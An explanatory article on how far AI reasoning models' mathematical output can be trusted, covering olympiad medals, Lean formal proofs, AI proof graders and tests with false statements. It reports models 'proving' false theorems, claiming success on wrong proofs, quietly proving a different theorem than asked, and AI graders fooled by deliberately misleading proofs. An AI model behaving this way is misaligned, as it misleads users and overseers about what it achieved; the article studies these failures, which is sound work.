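# Can the Outputs of AI Reasoning Models Be Trusted? What Gold Medals and Solved Open Problems Show, and How Results Are Checked

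## What scores measure and how proofs are checked

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. In 2025 such models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, and in 2026 they proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. These successes alone do not justify believing a model's next answer, because they show that a model can produce correct mathematics but not how much incorrect mathematics it also produces or how a reader could tell the two apart.

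The intermediate steps are mostly ordinary text, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance. This text may not match the computation that produced the answer, and users often see only the finished solution, so graders have to assess that solution.

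### Final answers and proofs

The easiest way to grade mathematics is to compare a final answer, usually a single number or formula, with an answer key. A computer can do this for thousands of questions. But a correct answer gets full credit even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, an objection that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises against the usual mathematics benchmarks.

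Grading a proof means reading the argument and deciding whether each step follows. That normally takes an expert, and models do worse on it. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded the models' proofs without knowing which model had written them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got 75% on follow-up questions with a final answer but gave a complete proof for only 49% of the problems. (Not every problem had follow-up questions, so the two percentages do not cover quite the same ground.)

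A right answer can be good evidence of a sound argument. Yeadon and colleagues gave three leading models 79 difficult physics questions, and 154 of the 237 solutions ended in the correct answer. Of those 154, 24 contained a reasoning error, but the error invalidated the argument in only two. This kind of evidence requires an answer key, though, and open problems don't have one. For many famous conjectures, the final answer is also just a yes or no that anyone could guess.

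Someone who reads that an AI has proved a theorem can separately question whether the statement is true, whether the argument is valid, and whether the statement means what the announcement says. An invalid argument can still reach a true conclusion, and even a valid one can prove something other than the advertised result, because the statement includes an extra condition or uses a term with an unusual definition. An answer key tests only truth. A human referee mainly checks validity, but will usually notice if the theorem is not the one in the title. A computer proof checker tests validity far more strictly than any referee, but it can't check whether the statement matches the announcement.

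### Scores and precision

A score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. Precision is the share of correct outputs among those that someone presents or accepts as correct. The two numbers are the same if a model attempts every problem in a test, but they can differ if it may decline to answer. A model that answered only ten of a hundred questions, all correctly, would score 10% with perfect precision. The models that Schmitt and colleagues tested, however, almost never abstained, even on open problems, and produced convincing wrong proofs where the mathematicians would have much preferred an admission of failure. A score on one test is also weak evidence of precision on harder problems.

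MathArena, an evaluation project based at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, has measured this tendency. Its researchers took statements from the abstracts of new papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A false statement has no valid proof, so every claimed proof is an error. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad but claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 98% on the olympiad and claimed to prove about 28% of them. The test is harsh, since asking for a proof implies that one exists. Someone who asks a model to prove an open conjecture may also be asking it to prove a false statement without knowing it.

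An invented example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose a model claims to have solved 900 open problems, and 50 of the solutions are right. An announcement could truthfully list 50 solved problems, but a reader who picked one of the 900 solutions at random would have only a 5.6% chance of picking a correct one. Now add a checker that passes 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). On average it passes 47.5 of the 50 right solutions and 85 of the 850 wrong ones, so precision, the share of passed solutions that are right, rises to 47.5/132.5, or about 36%. Running the passed solutions through a second checker of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, raises precision to about 84%.

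| Checking (invented numbers) | Right solutions left | Wrong solutions left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 850 | 5.6% |
| One checker | 47.5 | 85 | 36% |
| Two independent checkers | 45.1 | 8.5 | 84% |
| Two checkers, where the second passes half of the wrong solutions that got past the first | 45.1 | 42.5 | 51% |

In general, if there are R right and W wrong solutions, and a checker passes a share s of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then

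precision after checking = sR / (sR + fW).

When W is much larger than R, precision depends almost entirely on f. A checker that never rejected a right solution but still passed 10% of the wrong ones would raise precision only from 36% to 37%, while cutting the original checker's false acceptance rate to 5% would raise it to 53%. Precision also depends on the mix of problems. If 800 of the 900 solutions had been right, a single pass through the original checker would have given a precision of almost 99%. The same checker can therefore have very high precision on contest problems but low precision on open ones.

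*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the false acceptance rate separately, because a checker with high overall accuracy can still have a high false acceptance rate. If 95% of the proofs in a test set were right, a checker that passed everything would be 95% accurate without catching a single wrong proof.

Two AI checkers are unlikely to reach the 84% in the table because their errors are probably correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that picked the better of two responses. Ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation ρ of 0.21. By a standard approximation, n judges provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 3.5 in this case. Three stronger judges from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but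 they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The size of the effect may be different for checking proofs, which is a different task from choosing between two responses.

Some evidence, however, supports using a different model as the second checker. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models that checked other systems' work overlapped on only 16% of their errors in research tasks and 21% in coding tasks. This still falls short of independence. If each model erred on 5% of items, only about one error in twenty would be shared by chance. Schmitt and colleagues also saw different models separately arrive at the same wrong shortcut in a proof, which could easily be mistaken for agreement.

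A checker can also become less reliable when a model uses its feedback to revise proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a set-up in which one copy of a model writes proofs while another grades them and sends back comments. After several rounds, the grader sometimes accepted deeply flawed proofs almost in full, probably because revision removes only the faults the grader can detect.

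### Formal proofs and Lean

A proof written in ordinary mathematical language always skips steps, but the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago requires every step. In Nesterov's (2026) restatement, in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper in that form.

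Computers make the standard workable. A formal proof is a proof in a programming language in which a computer checks every step against fixed logical rules. Among mathematicians the most popular language for this is Lean, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes. A complete Lean theorem can be three lines long:

```
theorem one_plus_one :
    1 + 1 = 2 := by
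  rfl
```

The top line names the theorem and the middle line states it. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tells Lean that both sides give the same result when computed. Lean turns this into a full logical derivation and passes it to its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, Lean reports an error.

The kernel makes this arrangement useful for AI output because it should reject a bad proof even if everything outside it is enormous or the proof comes from a model that nobody trusts. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), tells users in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that they need to trust only the small kernel. Kernels have had bugs, however, and one let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers therefore urge users to run proofs through several separately written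 checkers, in the hope that no two share a bug, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, all harmless. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. Anyone can declare more axioms, and a single false one is enough to prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives an example that assumes a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 from it.

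The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. With `sorry` in place of `rfl`, Lean accepts the theorem and prints a warning, and it would do the same for 1 + 1 = 3. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers, compares it to a universal proof that closes any goal. People use it to sketch a long argument and fill in the parts later. But a theorem that looks finished may rest on an earlier lemma whose proof is still `sorry`, and the editor will still mark the theorem as accepted. Lean records every `sorry` as an axiom named `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells readers to run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and to look for any beyond the standard three.

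Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count, and any new proof can cite them. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says the library covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good part of graduate study. Human experts review its contents, so readers can usually trust that a Mathlib definition means what it appears to mean.

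Lean's kernel checks the proof, but people must check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In the post's Lean version, a, b and c can be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Lean would reject any attempted proof, so people would soon notice this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of it and the error will stay hidden until someone reads the statement closely.

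For most of Lean's history, the main obstacle to formal checking was labour. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, using other proof assistants. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had produced in 11 days from existing mathematics. Using AI to translate written mathematics into a formal language is called autoformalization, and it has made formal checking practical for a great deal of machine-written work.

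### Mistakes in human proofs

Proofs written by people also contain gaps and mistakes. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated search for errors in more than 65,000 mathematics papers. It found error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field, and errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler. These rates depend on how accurately the software identified errors. Mathematicians can also be unsure of their own proofs. According to de Moura, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, spent much of 2019 on a single proof and in 2020 still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin then checked the proof in Lean and needed to make only minor corrections.

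Most errors in published work are small. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states in Lean, without proofs, the main theorems of 50 recent papers from one of the field's top journals. Seven of the theorems were false as printed, nearly always because a trivial assumption was missing. One bounded a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ but did not exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero. The team wrote the Lean statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one, but a later audit by AI models still found mistakes in 11 of them.

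## Gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad

### Full proofs in spring 2025

By early 2025, reasoning models did well in contests that grade only a final answer. To see whether they could also write proofs, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where students must prove everything they claim. The team tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, before any solution could have reached the models' training data, and added five more later. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for every problem, and two of them independently graded each solution from 0 to 7 points.

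The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points (30%), and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The same models scored much higher on the AIME, which is a qualifying exam for the USAMO and requires only final answers. The AIME figures below come from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | AIME 2025 (final answers) | USAMO 2025 (full proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 89% | 30% |
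| o3 | 89% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 70% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 66% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 2% |

The USAMO is also harder than the AIME, so the need for proofs doesn't explain the whole gap. The AIME scores may also be slightly too high, since Balunovic and colleagues found very similar problems online for eight of the 30 questions, though mostly for easy ones. But the graders also saw faults that can't be found by checking final answers. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Other models noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, which often leads to the right answer but isn't a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find.

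Petrov and colleagues found that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, which makes these scores matter more. Students, by contrast, usually know whether they have solved a problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks. Counting only full marks as correct, fewer than 1% of their claims of success were right.

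### The 2025 medals

Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Queensland, Australia. According to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), no AI system had reached the gold threshold before, and both companies used general-purpose reasoning models. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that Google had already earned a silver-medal score in 2024. The software developer Simon Willison found the 2025 result much more impressive because a single model finished within the time limit and nobody had to translate the problems beforehand. The model had the same time as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours with three problems in each.

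Both systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, which was about the best way to tile a 2025 × 2025 grid. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on the sixth problem and only six solved it. Five students got full marks on the exam, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). Both systems scored 35, exactly the gold threshold that year, so losing one more mark would have dropped either to silver.

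Google DeepMind and OpenAI used different graders. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes how grading normally works, based on the writer's experience as a grader, or "coordinator", in both years. Before the exam, the organisers set a marking scheme that assigns points to each typical kind of progress. After the exam, each country's team leader goes through the students' solutions, and coordinators from the host country settle the marks with the leader. IMO coordinators also graded Google DeepMind's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said that graders had found the proofs clear and precise. MWN Lifestyle reports that OpenAI instead had former olympiad medallists review its proofs.

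Official grading also had weaknesses. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* criticizes the lack of any explanation of what official certification of an AI result would involve, and raises a concern about transparency. The olympiad publishes every student's marks, including zeros, but if companies can withhold poor results, the published ones will make AI systems look better than they are on average.

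Dolinar also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results. The IMO did not know how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the scores. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes this statement in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025). Neither company disclosed how many attempts it had made for each proof it submitted or how it had chosen among them.

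Many systems write several solutions to a problem and submit the one they rate highest, a method called best-of-n. Riehl compares it to a group of students who work separately and hand in only the best solution. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 97% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 32 attempts (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97), although it still has to select a correct one. Someone who asks the same model once has only a 10% chance of getting a correct solution.

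Balunovic and colleagues tested publicly available models on the 2025 IMO problems using best-of-n. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them itself in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. One grader looked through some of the proofs before selection and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. The medals therefore went to experimental systems far stronger than anything the public could use that summer.

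Two other companies wrote their proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them. Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four, enough for a silver medal. Riehl points out that people had to rewrite the problems in a form these systems could handle, and that the systems then took days to solve them.

### Perfect scores in 2026

*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week, according to *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

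According to RedNote, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, then had to submit their solutions by a deadline. The rules banned human help during the test, and the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. This procedure is clearer than the one in 2025, when OpenAI arranged its own grading, but it doesn't specify how many solutions a system could write before submitting one.

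Unofficial tests suggest that several other systems could have matched these scores. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a post by the coding-tool company Cline, describes a rerun in which graders did not know which model had written each proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 42 points in that rerun.

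A gold medal also took fewer points in 2026. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the threshold as 29, so four complete solutions and one more point were enough. Comparisons of "gold-medal performance" across years can therefore mislead unless they include the scores.

### What contest conditions leave out

An olympiad has only six problems. Suppose they are a random sample from a large stock of similar problems, and a system solves each one with the same probability p. After 5 successes in 6, the exact 95% confidence interval for p (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from 35.9% to 99.6%. At the lower end, the system would solve five or more problems only 2.5% of the time:

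6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.359.

At the upper end, it would solve five or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.996.

Even a perfect 6 out of 6 raises the lower end to just 54.1%. But several systems got perfect scores on the 2026 exam, so luck is not a good explanation for that year's results as a whole. Those results are strong evidence that the best models can solve most olympiad problems.

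But p does not measure precision, the share of submitted proofs that are correct. If one system solves five problems and gives up on the sixth, and another solves five and submits a confident but worthless proof for the sixth, both score 35 points and earn the same medal. The first system's precision is 100%, while the second's is 83%, so someone deciding whether to believe the next proof would much prefer the first.

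Contest problems also differ from open ones in ways that make errors less likely. The organisers already have a solution to every problem, so a contestant knows that a fairly short argument exists and that anything the exam says to prove is true. Length matters because errors accumulate. If each step of a proof independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, a 50-step proof would be free of errors 95% of the time, but a 2,000-step proof only 14% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and real models can go back and fix mistakes, but a long proof still has more places to go wrong.)

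Grading an olympiad solution is also easier than refereeing a new theorem, because coordinators have a marking scheme and know the standard solutions, and a referee has neither. Most importantly, an expert grades every olympiad solution. When a model scores 35 points, someone else has identified its wrong answers, but a user who asks it a question at home gets an answer that no expert has checked.

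Riehl's experience with chatbots suggests that contest success may not carry over evenly to research. In 2025, the chatbots tended to be right about standard topics in Riehl's field but subtly wrong about recent work. Every model Riehl asked wrongly assumed that a fact about ordinary categories (a kind of algebraic structure) also held for certain infinite-dimensional ones. This is one mathematician's impression of models that are now old.

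### Asking models to prove false statements

Olympiad problems never require a proof of something false, so researchers have built tests that do. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a model turn problems from 2025 competitions into false but plausible-looking statements. An IMO medallist reviewed the results, which left 504 false statements. For example, one USAMO problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version is to prove that it has none. An AI judge decided whether each response tried to prove the false statement, and it agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

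GPT-5 did best but "proved" 29% of the false statements. The rates for the other leading models were 34% for GPT-OSS-120B, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40% for Grok 4 Fast, 43% for Grok 4 and 47% for o4-mini. Four open models from Qwen and DeepSeek ranged from 56% to 70%. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to accept whatever the user asserts.

The models usually "proved" false theorems more often when the problems were harder. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of a proof problem 22% of the time when it could solve the original, and 48% of the time when it could not. This is a concern for research, where people turn to models for problems that nobody has solved. The rate also rose, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when the researchers made it look as though the model itself had proposed the false theorem. That could be a problem for systems that invent their own conjectures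 and then try to prove them.

Models did better, sometimes much better, when told to check the statement before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 percentage points. But much of the improvement came from responses that proved the correct theorem instead, without telling the user that the original statement was wrong. A user who read only the conclusion could easily miss the change. Asking two of the models how confident they were and choosing the most or least confident of 16 responses made little difference, apart from one modest gain.

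BrokenArXiv, the MathArena researchers' newer test described earlier, uses altered claims from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports results for 87 false statements, which show that an olympiad score is a poor predictor of this kind of reliability.

| Model | USAMO 2026 score | False research statements it claimed to prove (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 62% |
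| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 61% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 96% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 45% | 91% |

Models that did better on olympiad problems generally also did better on false statements. But once models get nearly full marks in a contest, as the top two did, their scores can no longer show even a large improvement in reliability.

A model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only false statements. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to judge whether mathematical statements were true. Training raised its score from 40% to 87% on a version of BrokenArXiv that asks models to disprove the false statements. But on a set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the trained model was only 64% accurate and rejected more than half of the true ones, so much of the apparent progress came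 from answering "false" more often.

GPT-5.5's result is unlikely to have the same explanation, since a model that rejected everything could not score 98% on an olympiad. But the two tests use different problems, so they do not show how often GPT-5.5 would reject a true research statement. A balanced test of the leading models would measure this and give a better estimate of how far to trust them when nobody yet knows whether a statement is true.

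### Did the medals predict the research results?

In 2025 many mathematicians doubted that the medals meant much for research. Riehl contrasted a nine-hour exam with research problems that can take nine years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there." But within about a year models had proved famous open conjectures, so those who took the medals as a sign that research results were coming were right.

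Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals mostly realised potential already visible in public models in March 2025. Models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of what they needed to solve many USAMO problems, even though none did well at first. If so, o3-mini's 2% score on the USAMO accurately measured its finished proofs but was a poor guide to what slightly better models would soon be able to do.

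Contest results can therefore help forecast what models will achieve, but they are much less help in judging a particular proof. In the second round of First Proof, which tests models on research questions, the best model got six or seven of the ten "basically right", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. That would have seemed remarkable in early 2025, but a reader with one of those ten answers and no expert to consult would still have faced roughly a one-in-three chance that it was wrong.

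## AI models that grade written proofs

Experts marked the proofs that won gold medals, but there are too few experts to read everything that reasoning models now write. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset of 435 machine-written proofs that five people marked from 0 to 7. The markers had experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. On the 41% of proofs marked by more than one person, the marks were within one point of each other only 87.5% of the time.

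Training a model takes far more marking than this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ProofVerifier* that people would need at least 1,200 hours just to label 20,000 proofs as right or wrong, so researchers have started using reasoning models as graders.

### How a model grades a proof

The grader is usually an ordinary reasoning model prompted with the problem, the proof and instructions to check every step and award a mark, often from 0 to 7. The prompt may also include a reference solution and a marking scheme. For a USAMO problem about the roots of a polynomial, the ProofBench scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of the three main steps. It also limits the mark to 5 if the proof of the final lemma is flawed. The grader writes an assessment and a mark. Because the mark can change from one run to the next, researchers often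 run the grader several times and take the median or the most common mark.

Ma and colleagues compared six models as graders of proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six contests. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them good.

The best grader was o3. Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, its marks were off by 1.68 points on average and too high by an average of 0.92. With both, the average error fell to 0.96 and the marks were no longer too high on average. Without either, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave marks that were about 2.6 points too high on average. Taking the median of five o3 runs reduced the error slightly, to 0.93, and the team named this version ProofGrader.

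*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) leaves both aids out of its tests because referees of new theorems have neither. The o3 results suggest that lacking the aids matters most when grading bad proofs. Without them, o3 overgraded proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points.

Raw agreement with experts can be as misleading as overall accuracy. A grader that marked every ProofBench proof as failing would agree with the experts 78% of the time, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026). Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Several cheap graders had kappas between 0.61 and 0.73 on these pass-or-fail decisions, so they detected real differences between proofs but fell well short of matching the experts.

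### Choosing the best of many attempts

A grader can also pick the winning proof in best-of-n, described in the previous section. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Different graders each chose one proof per problem. The table gives the average expert mark for each grader's choices.

| How the proof was chosen | Average expert mark (out of 7) |
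|---|---|
| A grader that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| A "human oracle" that always takes the proof with the highest expert mark | 4.62 |

ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the yes/no grader and the best possible choice:

(4.14 − 2.48) / (4.62 − 2.48) = 1.66 / 2.14 ≈ 0.78.

One reason is that a yes/no grader cannot rank the proofs it accepts. If it passes five of the 16, it cannot score a complete proof above one with a gap. The marking scheme also helped. Without it, o3 chose noticeably worse proofs, even when it gave marks from 0 to 7.

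This is a strong result for selection, but the best available proof may still be wrong. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, reused the same proofs and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as correct. By that standard, only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16 attempts, so even a perfect selector would have returned a wrong proof for the other 15.

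Many attempts also give a grader more chances to accept a wrong proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 32 different wrong proofs and the grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs. If the grader's mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of the 32 with probability 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. A reader who sees only the accepted proof needs to know how many attempts came before it.

### Proofs written to look right

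In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, whereas the ProofBench proofs contain the models' own mistakes. Each inserted error, such as a missing justification or a theorem used where its conditions fail, should lose particular points in the marking scheme. The resulting 48 solutions closely resembled correct ones. Two experts marked each solution independently and then agreed on a final mark.

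The study measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so giving a 7 instead of a 0 counts 49 times as much as giving a 1. The two experts' independent marks had a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models reached 0.70, which some educational testers treat as the minimum for automated scoring. The best result was 0.69 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and 0.53 without them. The table shows results for some of the models, using the most common mark from 16 runs.

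| Grader | Agreement, with scheme | Average error, with scheme | Agreement, without scheme | Average error, without scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning on) | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning on) | 0.52 | +1.23 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
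| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

A positive average error means the grader was too generous. One passage in the paper's appendix gives the opposite interpretation, but the paper's own definition and examples support this one. The sample is small. Its newest models date from spring 2026, so better graders probably exist now.

Ospanov and colleagues do not report false acceptance rates. Average error cannot replace them, because a grader that passes some bad proofs and fails some good ones can have an average error near zero. The paper does describe individual false acceptances. One solution to the sixth problem, about sharing out cupcakes, deserved 0 because it set up the wrong graph at the start. Without a marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave it 0.69 points on average and listed six major faults, including the graph. With the scheme, Kimi gave it 7 out of 7 in all 16 runs. Gemini 3 Pro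 most often gave it 6, deducting for the wrong graph but giving full marks for the later steps that depended on it.

Ospanov and colleagues think that weaker graders match the proof to the marking scheme line by line. A line might award points for using Hall's theorem, a standard result about pairing things up. The bad proof mentions Hall's theorem, so the grader awards the points without checking whether the proof applies the theorem to the right graph. Ma and colleagues saw similar mistakes in ProofGrader, which sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though the proofs' central claims were false.

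Without a marking scheme, every grader in Ma and colleagues' tests became more generous, while most of the graders in the table above became harsher. This may be because the proofs in the newer study are edited copies of the reference solution, so they fit the scheme unusually well even where they are wrong.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs did little to correct these mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark in all its runs on 38 of the 48 solutions, and its majority vote was no better overall than a single run. Voting removes only random variation, so an error that the grader makes every time remains. Combining different models doesn't reliably help either. Mahdavi and colleagues found that combinations of different graders were generally no better at choosing proofs than the best single grader. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers general grading tasks,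 likewise found that a majority of three language models never beat the most accurate individual grader.

Ospanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by having the grader write the best case it could for each mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which case best fitted the proof. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced the average error from +1.38 to +0.34. The grader had to argue for a 0 as seriously as for a 6, which made the consequences of the wrong graph harder to overlook. But the procedure needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet be used on open problems.

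Writing misleading proofs by hand is slow, so the team automated it with a system called TROJAN. The model Claude Opus 4.6 receives a problem, its solution, the marking scheme and a target mark for each item. It writes a proof with believable mistakes that should lose exactly the intended points. It then grades its own work and revises any part that would earn too much or too little, for up to five rounds. TROJAN produced 200 proofs. Experts checked 50 of them, and about 83% of the intended marks were within one point of the experts' marks.

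Graders found the TROJAN proofs slightly easier to mark than the handmade ones, but both kinds revealed grading weaknesses that ordinary machine-written proofs had not. Given a marking scheme, the small model Qwen3.5-27B had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench but only 0.36 on the handmade set. Training it on TROJAN proofs raised its kappa on the handmade set to 0.47. Without a marking scheme, its agreement on that set remained close to zero after training.

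### Style, prompts and false premises

A grader can also score well by using clues unrelated to mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of machine-written proofs that people had labelled right or wrong. They wrote a rule that called a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", right if the text contained a line of three dashes, and wrong otherwise. The rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separated sections with dashes.

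The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Mahdavi and colleagues had one small model grade 204 contest proofs, most of them wrong, using several prompts. With the most lenient prompt, the model passed 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With the strictest prompt, it passed 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it passed were correct.

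These figures also give a rough limit on the false acceptance rate. For every correct proof in the set, the number of wrong proofs that the grader passed is

(share of correct proofs passed) × (1 − precision) / precision.

This comes to about 4.5 for the lenient prompt and 0.64 for the strict one, a sevenfold difference. The lenient prompt passed at most all of the wrong proofs, so the strict prompt passed at most about 14% of them. Even so, 42% of the proofs the strict prompt passed were wrong, because the set contained so few correct ones.

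AI graders, like the provers in the previous section, have trouble with false premises. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, happened to include an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the attempted proofs zero, but AI graders rewarded them. Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions on a network were equivalent, although one direction of the claim was false. Some models correctly responded with a counterexample, but AI graders penalized them for not following the instructions.

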